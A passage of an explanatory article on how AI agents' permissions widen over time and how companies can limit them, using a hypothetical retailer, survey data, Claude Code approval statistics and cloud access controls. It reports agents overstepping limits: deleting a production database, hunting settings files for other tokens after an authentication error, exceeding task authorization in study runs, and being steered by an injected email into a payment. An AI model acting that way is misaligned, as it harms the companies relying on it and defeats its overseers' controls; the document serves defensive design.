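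An agent that works under an employee's account can gain permissions that no one granted it directly. According to the same article, that account may carry privileges the employee has collected over years, most of them unrelated to the agent's assignment.

Permissions that each look low-risk can also add up. Microsoft gives the example of an agent connected to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository, which together let it combine data and take actions that nobody approved as a whole. At the retailer, the engineer who connects the agent to the ticketing system in June may not know that a colleague gave it access to the customer table in March.

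### Why nobody asks for less

A missing permission stops work, while an unused one causes no errors or complaints. For example, when managers open a sales report and find it empty, the error message names the missing permission, and the data team has every reason to get it granted that morning. Under fail-safe defaults, which deny access unless it has been granted, nearly every complaint the platform team receives is therefore a request for more access.

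Removing a permission takes work and carries some risk for whoever does it. If an agent hasn't used the tax table since January, it may no longer need access, or it may need it only at the end of the financial year. An engineer who removes the access will be blamed if the year-end report fails, while leaving it in place will probably cause no trouble. tianpan.co's *AI Agent Permission Creep*, a post on a personal blog, observes that every new connection adds a permission, but nobody files a request to remove an old one.

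Even if every grant was right when someone made it, the agent ends up with every permission it has ever needed, while its current task may need only a few of them. Teams often intend to tighten permissions once they understand the agent better. In an interview for *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio says "that day rarely comes". By the time a team understands the agent better, the agent is useful and nobody wants to disrupt it.

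### What Claude Code users do as they gain experience

Permissions can also widen in practice while the policy stays the same. If an agent must wait for approval before each command, but the person approves everything, the approval step doesn't limit what the agent can do. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that an agent approved this way operates at a higher level of autonomy than its configuration states.

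By default, Claude Code asked users for approval before it ran a command or changed a file, until Anthropic announced a new default in August 2026. Users could let some or all actions run without approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people used these approvals, based on millions of interactions with Claude Code and the company's public programming interface. Its figures on experience cover interactive Claude Code use by people who signed up after 19 September 2025.

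The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let everything run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Anthropic writes that the gradual rise suggests "a steady accumulation of trust", but adds that some people may be adjusting the default to suit themselves as they get to know the product.

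Another possible explanation is that heavy users preferred fewer prompts from the start. The study appeared in February 2026, so anyone in this group who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five or more a day since signing up. Showing that experience changed people's habits would require following the same people from their first session to their 750th.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users, The Decoder reports. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step in advance to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That can work well for code in a workspace, but it would not have helped PocketOS, whose database was gone in nine seconds. It also does not work for the retailer's agent at night, when nobody is watching.

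When Claude Code asks for permission, users almost always approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave an acceptance rate of 93%, and the August 2026 article gives 97%. Most commands are harmless, and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, so a high rate doesn't prove carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which is stronger evidence that they approve commands carelessly, but a plan also gives people more to disagree with, including matters of taste.

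Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing harmful.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The share who refused fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. People working on a stranger's test project have less to lose than engineers protecting their own orders, so the retailer's staff might do better. Anthropic also published these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the decline fits the usual account of approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts after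 seeing too many.

Users also write rules to stop the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that allows certain shell commands, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic says 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is almost the same thing because a Python program can delete files or call a cloud service. Someone who only wants to run one test script without a prompt may allow "python" followed by anything. Also, 62% of users have at some point bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed.

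These users still intervene often. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding-agent sessions, found that users interrupted the agent or pushed back on 50.2% of prompts. Interruptions occurred in only 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, so most of this must be people objecting to work the agent had already produced. They seem to pay much more attention to results than to permissions.

All this evidence concerns people at their own computers, who get the benefit of each approval immediately. A platform team deciding on production access has different incentives and more time. The Claude Code data show how easily people can start approving requests out of habit, but not how often companies widen an agent's production role.

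### What companies report

Illumio, which sells software for containing attacks, surveyed 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Zorz reports that 70% said they now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Roughly three in ten would let an agent change a production environment or run a security investigation with nobody checking its work.

In the same survey, 84% of respondents said they could see how AI systems access their data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. When asked for their two main controls on AI, only a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, making it the least common answer. Built-in guardrails (instructions and constraints inside the AI system) were among the most common.

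The 70% figure is about approvals, so a company could truthfully answer yes whether it stopped checking an agent's draft emails or let an agent change its order table. The figure also depends on respondents' memories of the previous year. Better models, pressure to save money or a new manager could explain the change just as well as trust.

*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a smaller survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a not-for-profit industry body. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. The Alliance collected 228 responses online in January 2026 and analyzed them.

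Of these IT and security professionals, 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than their tasks need, though 53% agreed only "somewhat". When asked how often agents inherit access meant for a person or another system, 33% answered "sometimes" and 19% "often". Only 18% said an agent's access typically depends on its own permissions. Baron describes the same imbalance noted above, in which an agent that borrows an identity automatically receives that identity's permissions, but trimming them takes reviews, policy changes or manual work.

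These answers show that people who manage access believe agents have too much of it. Nobody compared the permissions agents held with the ones they used, or followed the same companies over time. Each sponsor also sells a remedy for the problem its survey found.

Self-reports are even weaker evidence about the effects of broad permissions. In Teleport's *2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026), 76% of organizations with over-privileged AI systems reported an incident, compared with 17% of those that kept to least privilege. Teleport, which sells identity software, commissioned the interviews with 205 security and infrastructure leaders and attributed the incidents to the broad access rather than to the AI.

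Broad permissions may lead to more incidents, since an agent with more permissions can do more damage, but the survey can't establish this. A company that has had an incident is likely to examine its permissions and discover that they were too broad, while a company without one may never check. Companies that run many agents also have more chances for an incident and more permissions to keep track of. The survey also found incidents at 72% of organizations that were confident in their AI deployments and 33% of the others. Confidence may have made some organizations careless, or the confident ones may have deployed more agents.

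### How much a clean record proves

A team that asks for wider permissions usually cites the agent's record. Suppose the retailer now uses the agent on all its data jobs, 50 times a day, and the last 300 runs have caused no harm.

Let p be the chance that a single run causes harm, and assume that the runs are independent. The chance that n runs in a row cause no harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long clean record would be a remarkable piece of luck. To find the largest p that the record leaves reasonably possible, statisticians commonly set that chance to 5%:

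(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If an agent completes n runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 runs without a failure, the bound is 1%, so an agent that runs 50 times a day could still fail as often as once every two days on average.

| Harmless runs in a row | Time needed at 50 runs a day | Failure rate still possible | Failures at that rate |
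|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | less than a day | 10% | 5 a day |
| 300 | 6 days | 1% | one every 2 days |
| 3,000 | 60 days | 0.1% | one every 20 days |
| 30,000 | 600 days | 0.01% | one every 200 days |

So failures could still happen about three times in a period as long as the clean record. To rule out a rate above one failure a year, the retailer would need three years without a failure, and it would probably replace the model several times before then.

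The bound is a worst case, and the real rate may be far lower, even zero. If the team started out considering every failure rate equally likely, its best estimate after 300 clean runs would be 1/302, or about 0.33%. At that rate, the agent would still fail about once every six days. Tests by the model's maker or experience at other companies could justify a lower estimate, but then the team would be relying on more than its own record.

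Other problems make the record weaker evidence than the formula suggests. The runs may not be independent, because 300 repairs of the same currency mistake test the agent on only one problem. They may also differ from future runs if the model changes or someone starts planting instructions in the delivery notes.

The team may also have missed some failures. If people notice only a share d of them, the bound rises to about 3/(n × d). If d is 13.6%, as in Anthropic's experiment, the bound after 300 apparently clean runs is about 7%. The retailer's share is unknown and may be much higher, especially for obvious damage such as an empty table. A few wrong amounts in a large table are easier to miss.

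### Why good reading doesn't prove safe writing

Suppose the agent had read-only access to production in all 300 runs. It could not have damaged an order table in any of them, so the absence of damage is no evidence about what it would do with write access.

If the agent found the right cause 300 times, it will probably choose the right rows to correct more often than an agent that kept getting the cause wrong. But a repair also requires it to write the correct command, apply it once, and recognize when to leave the data alone. Its work in the development workspace gives some evidence of these skills, though the team has told it that it may destroy things there. An agent that sensibly rebuilds a test table after a failed attempt might do the same to a live one.

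Mistakes also do more harm when an agent has write access. If a read-only agent gets the cause of a problem wrong, an engineer rejects the proposed fix and loses an hour. If an agent with write access gets it wrong, the retailer may lose a day's orders. A failure rate of up to 1% might be acceptable for the first agent and far too high for the second.

The logs of refused requests may be better evidence. Say the agent tried to update the live order table in four of the 300 runs, and the database refused each time. The agent did no damage, but it attempted a forbidden update in 1.3% of runs, with a 95% upper bound of about 3%. With write access, all four updates could have gone through. A team that counts only damage credits the agent for harm the boundary prevented, and then treats the clean record as a reason to remove the boundary.

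Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents in which its agents went further than the user intended. In one, an agent tried to change the structure of a production database. In another, an agent got an authentication error and began searching settings files for other tokens. In the second case, a log of refused requests would contain only the authentication error, so the team also needs to check what the agent did next.

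Someone has to read the refused requests in the log before counting them as warnings, because the agent may only have mistyped a table's name or tried a harmless command to find out what it was allowed to do. A log without refusals is also limited evidence that the agent is ready for wider permissions, since an agent told that production is read-only has little reason to try writing there. The team has to change that instruction when it grants write access.

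## How can the widening of permissions be prevented?

Every permission the agent receives saves an engineer on the retailer's data team some work, so the team has an incentive to add more. If the team also set the limit on those permissions, only its own restraint would keep them from widening. The design therefore lets the data team adjust the agent's permissions from week to week, but only within a limit that the platform team controls.

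On AWS, the ceiling is the permissions boundary, and the agent can use only the permissions that both its own policy and the boundary contain. A data engineer can remove the agent's access to the exchange-rate table the same afternoon it is no longer needed, or add access to a second job's logs if the boundary covers them. The platform team has to act only when a request exceeds the boundary. AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* explains why companies want to divide the work this way. Developers build the applications that need permissions, but releases slow down if security staff read every policy by hand.

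*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that hand work to other agents. It proposes "meta-permissions", which limit the permissions an agent may pass on, because an agent that is good at a task may not be able to judge whether another agent is trustworthy.

Separate ownership achieves little if the owner can't refuse requests. In *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter of a 2020 Google book on secure systems, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues warn that an engineer may not feel able to reject a suspicious request from a manager, or from someone standing at their desk. They suggest letting approvers refer a decision to a security team afterwards, or having someone independent audit a share of the approvals.

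### Policies kept as code

The retailer can keep the agent's policy as a file in a code repository. Changes to it go through a pull request, a review and the deployment pipeline, as the agent's fixes do. The repository then records who asked for each permission, who approved it and why, and the team can restore an earlier version. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) stores an agent's level of autonomy in a repository for the same reason, in fields that agents cannot change.

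A policy file can also include tests. Barrett and colleagues recommend listing what a role should and shouldn't be able to do, then trying each action before a change takes effect. For the sales-report agent, the tests might check that the platform allows it to read last night's orders but not to read payroll or change an order. Such tests catch mistakes that a reviewer overlooks, but only if someone thought to list the action.

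The file has no effect on changes made elsewhere. If an administrator edits the live role directly in the cloud console, the repository still shows the old version. The retailer should therefore let only the pipeline change the live policy, except in emergencies. Reviewers can also miss how much access a small edit grants. Replacing one table's name with an asterisk changes a single line but may open every table in the database.

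### Checking that a new policy grants nothing new

AWS offers an automated check for this problem. According to AWS's *CheckNoNewAccess*, the user supplies an existing policy, an updated policy and the policy type. If A(P) is the set of requests that policy P allows, the check passes only when:

A(updated policy) ⊆ A(existing policy)

The sign ⊆ means that every request in the first set is also in the second. A pass means the update allows no new access, and a failure means it might. AWS's *Checks for validating policies* explains that the software translates both policies into logical statements and compares them with a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. The software doesn't search for suspicious words or look at past activity.

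In one of AWS's examples, the existing policy lets people start and stop servers only if the server's owner tag matches their name. The updated policy leaves out that condition. It is shorter and lists no new actions, but it fails the check because people could now stop each other's servers.

A check for widened permissions gives different results depending on which policy the team compares the new one against. If the team uses the previous version, the check flags every widening, but each approved change becomes part of the next baseline. A team could add access to ten tables in ten approved steps without the check ever showing the total. If the team uses a fixed reference policy that sets the maximum permissions, the check flags anything above the maximum but misses small changes below it. The retailer can run both comparisons, asking a data engineer to review anything new and the platform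 team to approve anything above the maximum.

AWS's sample reference policy is a poor model for that maximum. It allows everything except one sensitive permission, which lets a program pass a privileged role to another service. In the walk-through, an engineer adds that permission and another to delete database tables. The comparison with the reference policy detects only the first. A second check, which searches for actions on a forbidden list, detects the other. A dangerous action that neither check covers would get through. The retailer should instead list what the agent may do, so that anything else fails.

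When someone opens a pull request, AWS's sample pipeline checks the policy and posts the result as a comment, which a reviewer can ignore. After the merge, it runs the checks again and installs the policy only if they pass. Because the second run enforces the limit, the data team must not be able to edit the pipeline or the reference policy.

The check covers only the policies it is given. It can't determine whether an account belongs to the company's AWS organization, and it misses a storage bucket that grants the agent access directly unless someone checks the bucket's policy too. When the software can't reach a definite answer, it fails the policy, so a pass is strong evidence about the policies compared. But a pass isn't evidence that the agent needs its existing access, since an agent with full administrator rights would pass every time.

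Permissions can widen without any change to an access policy. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines a widening as any change that allows at least one consequential request the old limits blocked, including higher spending limits and fewer required approvals. If the retailer stopped requiring a person to approve the agent's fixes, the agent could do more in production even though its AWS policy stayed the same.

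### Access that ends automatically

Just-in-time access gives the agent a higher permission only while a task needs it. Microsoft recommends keeping the agent's identity and basic role the same, making the added permission narrow, and removing it automatically when the task ends. If an unusual character in a customer's name stops the sales report, the platform team could let the agent read the relevant column for an hour.

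The permission itself has to expire, not just the credential. If the agent's program gets a new 60-minute credential from the same role every hour, the agent keeps its access indefinitely. *Pincer* (2026) observes that users rarely revoke permissions they granted under a deadline. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, found only a few recent works that deal directly with permissions. The research it covers offers ways to grant and check permissions but almost no ways to revoke them or let them expire.

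*CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes permissions that an agent keeps after it has finished using them from permissions it never needed. Automatic expiry addresses only the first kind. If the standard one-hour grant covers a whole customer table and the agent needs only one column, every new grant restores the unnecessary access.

An hour is also long enough to do damage, since the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. And frequent requests wear people down. *Pincer* proposes a language model that learns from a user's past decisions and answers requests on the user's behalf. That would reduce interruptions, but if the user approved almost everything, the model may learn to do the same.

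### Alerts, usage logs and reviews

Alerts can catch changes made outside the normal route. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews* recommends rules that detect changes to an agent's policies, role or boundary within moments and notify the security team. Without these rules, an unauthorized change may go unnoticed until the next review, weeks or months later. But the agent may already have used the new permission by the time anyone reads the alert. The retailer can keep the number of alerts manageable by paging someone only when a change doesn't match an approved pull request.

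Usage logs help identify permissions that are no longer needed. AWS's analyzer compares a role's permissions with the requests recorded in CloudTrail and lists the permissions the role hasn't used. It can also generate a narrower policy from what the agent did, but that policy can allow too much or too little.

Removing unused permissions may take away one the agent needs only rarely, such as access to the tax table at the end of the financial year. AWS therefore wants a person to decide whether an unused permission is still needed. The retailer could record each rare use next to the permission, with the name of someone who can explain it. It could also run the year-end job in the workspace under the reduced policy before applying that policy to production.

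A policy based on logs can also approve excessive access, because logs record what the agent used, which may be more than it needed. If the sales-report agent habitually read every shop's orders to investigate one shop, a policy generated from its logs would allow access to every shop's orders. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tested 13 models in 25,207 runs that gave them opportunities to exceed what a task authorized. The most capable models did so in 43% to 61% of runs, most often by collecting too much data early on. On 86% of the tasks analyzed, at least one run succeeded without exceeding what the task authorized, so the extra access was usually avoidable. The test doesn't measure how often agents exceed their authorization in ordinary use.

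Regular reviews bring these findings to people who can act on them. AWS advises reviewing agents more often if they have broad permissions or can change production data, and warns against reviewing every agent on the same schedule or only once a year. Microsoft adds that a team should reapprove an agent's permissions whenever its job changes substantially, and look at the combined effect of all the agent's roles. The retailer might review the sales-report agent every quarter, and immediately if someone asks it to handle refunds.

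A review can still become a formality. Barrett and colleagues say that a reviewer needs both to understand the work and to have the right objective, and that these needs can conflict. A colleague of the person under review knows why the access was necessary but may be reluctant to object. Google has teams review their own emergency access and leaves the search for security breaches to a central group. It also requires structured reasons for access that software can verify. If a support worker opens a customer's payment details and cites a case number, a program can check that the case belongs to that customer. At the retailer, whoever grants access to customer names could cite the failed run, and the platform could refuse the grant if no such run had failed.

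### How Google limits access for its own staff

Google developed many of these controls for human engineers. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019) describes the company's rule that every production change must be made by automation, validated by software beforehand, or made through an audited emergency procedure. The rule was meant to prevent both deliberate sabotage and ordinary accidents, such as typing the wrong server group or pasting a command into the wrong window.

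A simple calculation shows why trusting careful people isn't enough. Suppose each engineer has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake that causes a major outage. The chance of at least one such outage is less than 1.4% for a team of 14, but more than 75% for 1,400 engineers. The risk grows in the same way when a company gives many agents production access.

Google staff reach production through programs called safe proxies. In an example from Google's book, an engineer sends a proxy the command to stop a production job. The proxy records the command, checks that the engineer belongs to the right group and waits for a senior colleague to approve. It then runs the command and returns the output. The servers refuse direct connections except in emergencies, so engineers can't normally bypass the proxy.

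According to a Google security paper last updated in June 2024, engineers who need more access than the proxy allows can request temporary membership of a production role. They need a business reason and another person's approval, and the membership typically lasts less than a day. Google audits how people use this access so that it can make future requests unnecessary. If engineers keep requesting a powerful role to do the same small job, someone should build a tool that does only that job.

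Barrett and colleagues compare a tool built for one task with ordinary administrator access. Suppose a program has to send a new settings file to a web server. If it can log in and run any command, it can also shut the server down permanently or read the server's data. A short script can instead accept the file, check it and restart the server. The audit log is better too, because recording the file captures nearly everything the program did. But someone has to write the script, and the method becomes hard to manage when there are many different tasks.

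Google also prepares for its controls to fail. Its "breakglass" access bypasses the normal authorization system in an emergency. Barrett and colleagues advise restricting this access to a small group, monitoring every use, testing it regularly, and limiting some of it to specific locations with extra physical security. For Google's most critical services, even emergency access needs a second person's approval, except when Google has locked itself out. For that situation, it keeps keys offline on tamper-resistant hardware. Czapiński and Wolafka suggest tracking how often people use emergency procedures when there is no emergency.

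Google estimates that these rules could have prevented or reduced about 13% of the outages it evaluated. The figure depends on the judgement of its engineers, who classified a sample of incident reports and extrapolated to the rest. The controls can also cause problems, since a proxy can fail and block urgent work, or allow too much because of a mistake in its policy. *Testing Zero Touch Production Platforms and Safe Proxies* (2023), by the security consultancy Doyensec, adds that logs of command output can expose secrets if a company keeps them carelessly.

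Google's treatment of its staff is a better precedent for agents than its treatment of automation. Czapiński and Wolafka prefer automation partly because engineers have to fix a fault in it only once, while people join and leave teams all the time. That is true of a script that repeats the same reviewed steps, but an agent composes new commands for each task, and correcting one bad command doesn't ensure that it will avoid a similar one later. The one exception is emergency access, which the retailer should reserve for people because an agent might treat any refusal as an emergency.

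### Should an agent earn wider permissions?

People who design controls for agents disagree about whether a good record should earn an agent wider permanent permissions. Some would grant them once the agent meets measured standards. Others would keep the limit fixed and allow only temporary exceptions.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) defines four levels for agents. An Intern can only read and report. A Junior recommends actions that a person must approve, a Senior acts and then notifies people, and a Principal works autonomously within an approved area. To become a Senior, an agent must spend at least four weeks as a Junior, have more than 95% of its recommendations accepted and cause no critical incidents. Becoming a Principal takes another eight weeks and more than 99% accuracy. Each promotion also requires security checks, evidence of business value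 and approval from named owners. A significant incident automatically demotes a Principal.

Supporters of this approach say clear criteria let a company widen permissions deliberately instead of relying on impressions. Letting agents act also has a practical benefit. Malik (2026), in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, describes a Microsoft system that repairs faults in a cloud network. The system gains autonomy based on its success rate and on how often it takes unnecessary actions, needs rollbacks or is overruled by people. If it fails too often on one kind of incident, it loses autonomy for that kind. Malik reports that it resolved more than 90% of well-understood faults without human help and cut repair times from hours to minutes.

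These results come from Malik's own employer, and the paper doesn't give the number of incidents behind them. The system also had to be able to reverse every action and could affect only a limited number of devices at once. Those safeguards might have kept it safe even without a promotion scheme, so the results don't show that the scheme worked. Other research provides even less evidence. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) tested a formula for raising and lowering an agent's authority, but only in a simulation whose six levels had no actual permissions.

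Careless approval could also bring an agent close to the Alliance's 95% threshold, whatever the quality of its recommendations. Claude Code users approve more than 90% of permission prompts, including some they haven't read properly. The Alliance's example of an unnamed healthcare IT team doesn't show whether the threshold is reliable, because it ends while people are still approving every action.

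*Read-Only Is a Trust Level, Not a Feeling*, a post from the authorization software vendor Permit, argues for judging the operation instead of the agent. In its sample policy, an agent with a higher trust level may draft changes to production, but restarting a service, deploying code or changing permissions requires approval at every trust level. The approver must hold a specific role and have logged in within the last 15 minutes, and the request needs a change ticket.

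The case for this approach is that a deleted table does the same harm however good the agent's record is. A clean record also can't rule out rare failures, and the authorization drift study found that more capable models aren't necessarily more restrained. The drawback is that every exception takes someone's time, and people who approve many exceptions start to do it carelessly.

The two approaches call for different evidence:

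| | Earned permissions | Fixed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for a permanent change | Good results over time on the same kind of action, security tests and no serious incidents | A recurring need, and a tool whose worst possible use would do tolerable harm |
| Value of a clean record | Can justify acting without approval | Can support a temporary exception, but not a wider limit |
| Response to failure | Automatic demotion | Withdrawal of the exception, or a redesign of the tool |

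The entries for a fixed limit partly follow from Google's practice, because Permit's post doesn't explain when the limit itself should change.

Several supporters of earned permissions accept restrictions that bring them closer to their opponents. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) requires a person to authorize each promotion but lets the system demote an agent automatically. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* rejects a single trust score. In its example, an agent that trades small amounts well does not gain permission to borrow money or transfer funds. The paper also disregards evidence that has expired or doesn't apply, which would matter whenever the retailer replaced the model. *The Agentic Company OS* lets an agent earn autonomy one skill at a time but always requires approval for sensitive actions such as large refunds.

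That compromise makes sense for the retailer. A record of good results is a reasonable basis for dropping the approval step when the agent can undo the action and the possible harm is small. But the limit should stay fixed if one mistake could destroy the order table, because the retailer can't realistically collect a long enough record to justify removing it.

### A request to rerun failed jobs

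Suppose the data team asks the platform team to "let the agent rerun failed production jobs". Over three months, 20 nightly jobs have failed. Twelve failed because of a lost connection or a full disk, and worked when an engineer reran them after the problem had cleared. The engineers are tired of getting up at 3 a.m. to rerun jobs.

The data team opens a pull request that adds permission to start any production job. The automated check compares the new policy with the platform team's maximum and fails it, because the maximum doesn't include permission to start jobs. The pipeline doesn't install the policy, so the two teams have to discuss the change.

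The platform team finds that the permission would allow much more than a rerun, because anyone who can start a job can also choose which version of the code to run. The agent could run its own unreviewed code with the job's production account, bypassing the protected branch and human review. The agent built its good record by reading logs and proposing fixes, so that record doesn't show that it would use this permission safely.

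Even a rerun might cause harm. The sales job adds each shop's total to the report table as it goes, so if it stops halfway and restarts, some shops appear twice. Malik's system records whether each operation gives the same result when repeated, and the sales job does not. The data team therefore changes the job to replace the whole night's figures in one transaction.

While the engineers work on this, the platform team allows temporary exceptions. The agent can ask the on-call engineer for permission to start the sales job once within 30 minutes. Each request still wakes the engineer, but it shows what the agent needs. After four weeks, the agent has made five requests, all to rerun the sales job with the released code and the original settings.

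The platform team then builds a tool called "rerun_sales_report". The agent supplies only the identifier of the failed run.

| The original request would have allowed | The new tool allows |
|---|---|
| Any production job | The sales report only |
| Any version of the code | The released version |
| Any settings | The settings of the failed run |
| A start at any time | A start only if the run failed and no other run is in progress |
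| Any number of starts | Two a night, after which an engineer takes over |

The tool runs outside the workspace with a credential that the agent can't read. A separate program counts the reruns. Barrett and colleagues recommend this kind of separation because a bug in one program is then unlikely to disable the other.

To let the agent call this tool, the platform team adds one permission to the maximum. It also adds tests to check that attempts to rerun the payroll job, use unreleased code or start a third run are refused. The agent still can't write to production directly, but it can now cause one kind of change there, replacing a single night's report. The policy should record this as a widening. If someone plants an instruction in a log, the most the agent can do with the tool is rerun a failed report twice.

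If the sales job then runs without trouble for four months, AWS's analysis may list the permission as unused. The platform team can keep it because the policy file records its purpose. If the retailer replaces the sales job, the team should remove the permission and the tool together.

Someone will eventually ask to add the payroll job to those the agent may rerun. A supporter of earned permissions might count 50 successful sales reruns as some evidence, though from a different kind of job. A supporter of a fixed limit would ask what happens if payroll runs twice. If staff would be paid twice, the sales reruns are irrelevant until the data team changes the payroll job to prevent that.

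## How do enforced boundaries still fail?

Even if the retailer's platform team controls the agent's limit and every system on the path refuses what its policy forbids, the agent can still cause harm. A policy engine checks only whether a given identity may take a given action on a given resource. It can apply the policy correctly while the agent is using the wrong identity, acting for someone who lacks the permission, or making a mistake that its permissions allow.

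### Agents that inherit someone else's access

The data team wants to use the agent inside an old reporting application, so an engineer builds a copy of the agent into it. The application logs in with a service account created years ago to read orders. Later projects gave that account access to supplier payments and customer emails, so the agent can now pay suppliers. The platform team's boundary still limits the agent's own role, but this copy uses the application's account instead.

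Convective's *AI Agents Inherit Ten Years of App Permissions. Audit First*, a blog post from a consultancy that maintains old business software, describes a typical ten-year-old system as having a service account created for one connection that now serves six, access still granted to vendors whose contracts have ended, and an administrator's password shared since the system was built. A team can spend two weeks deciding what its agent may do without changing any of these. Controls from an agent's vendor may not help either. In September 2026, GitHub began letting administrators restrict the commands, files and network addresses its coding agent uses, but those rules don't cover an agent that a company builds into its own application.

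Convective sells this kind of work and bases its claims on experience rather than measurements. It does cite a Cloud Security Alliance paper, which reports that 47% of the accounts and keys used by software had not been changed for more than a year.

The best remedy is to give the agent its own identity. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* distinguishes separate identities, which let the logs show whether an agent or a person acted, from separate permissions, which ensure that the agent never inherits a person's access. Companies often treat the two as one. AWS also warns against sharing one service account among several agents, because investigators then can't tell which agent made a change.

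Giving an agent a dedicated role isn't enough if the agent can switch to an engineer's role, which AWS accounts can allow. AWS therefore recommends that each human role's trust policy, which lists who may take on the role, refuse agents. It also recommends an organization policy that stops any identity tagged as an agent from taking on a role tagged for human operators. The organization policy wouldn't stop an agent whose role someone forgot to tag.

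When an agent works for a person, AWS suggests using a token that names both the agent and the person. The agent never receives the person's credentials, but the systems it calls can check what that person is allowed to see.

Michael Scott, security chief at the data-access company Immuta, would restrict the agent further. In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, he argues that an agent deserves less trust than the person using it, because it may find uses for access that nobody anticipated. At the retailer, this means an action should go through only if both the person and the agent are permitted to take it. If a finance director with access to payroll asks the sales-report agent a question, the agent shouldn't gain access to payroll as a result.

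When an agent must run inside an old application, Convective recommends listing every credential the application holds before deciding what the agent may do. The team should ask each provider what the credential can access, regardless of its original purpose, then assign it an owner and revoke it if nobody can justify keeping it. At PocketOS, this check might have revealed that a token created for web domains could also delete volumes.

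### The confused deputy

An agent whose own identity has narrow permissions can still get a program with broader permissions to act for it. Hardy named this fault in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), using what he called a nearly true story from Tymshare, which rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler, which translated code into a form the machine could run, kept usage statistics in a file in a system directory. The staff let the compiler update that file by giving it permission to write anywhere in the directory, which also held the billing records.

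The compiler let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the staff, and no way to indicate which it was using. Hardy notes that its code was correct when written and became wrong only when the staff added the permission. Checking for the billing file's name wouldn't have protected other sensitive files. Tymshare added a command for choosing between the two authorities, but some of its programs soon needed more than two.

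Hardy's solution was a capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a file name. A user without access to the billing file would have no capability for it, so they couldn't give one to the compiler.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) states the condition for agents. If R is the set of permitted pairs of an identity and a resource, an agent is a confused deputy when it uses a resource for a user even though:

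(user, resource) ∉ R and (agent, resource) ∈ R

The sign ∈ means "is in", and ∉ means "is not in". The shop manager who asks the agent about last night's total meets this condition if the agent's answer draws on other shops' orders.

An agent can also get around its own limits by using another agent as its deputy. Suppose the retailer's customer-service agent can correct order amounts. The sales-report agent, which has read-only access, finds the amounts in pounds and asks the customer-service agent to convert them. The database accepts the update because the customer-service agent has permission, so the sales-report agent has in effect changed production. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that language models are especially prone to this because their training generally doesn't teach them to question the authority behind an instruction. In a variant, the first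 agent launches a new agent that has the permissions the first one lacks.

The request may also come from an outsider. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, where one message requests a payment. The agent passes this request to a finance agent without mentioning that its own task was only to read, and the finance agent pays. The payment service receives a valid credential and has no way to detect that the request came from an email. If the user is allowed to make payments herself, the condition above wouldn't detect the problem, which is that she didn't permit payments as part of this task.

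*DelegateGuard* (2026) proposes carrying the limits of the original task through every handover. A trusted program turns the user's authorization into a grant that specifies the purpose, the operations, where data may go and how far agents may pass the work on. Each agent can then pass on the same authority or less:

authority passed on ⊆ authority received

In the invoice case, the first grant would cover only reading, so the payment would fail as long as the payment service checked the grant as well as the finance agent's credential. The method can't correct a first grant that is too broad.

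A simpler rule would be enough for the retailer's two agents. The tool that corrects orders could check who started the request and refuse if that person or agent isn't allowed to make the correction directly. It would need a reliable record of how the request was passed along, because the sales-report agent could falsely claim that a manager had approved the change. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) therefore requires cryptographic proof that the authority passed on at each handover traces back to a grant from a human.

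Cloud services can be deputies too, because one service often acts on a customer's behalf in another. AWS lets the owner of a resource limit such requests to those from a particular account or resource, and it recommends naming the exact resource. If the retailer named only its account, any agent in that account could still use the service as its deputy.

Withdrawing an agent's permission may not stop work it has already handed to other agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that those agents can keep running after someone shuts down the one that started them. The platform should therefore interrupt every agent that depends on the withdrawn permission.

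### Harmless permissions that combine

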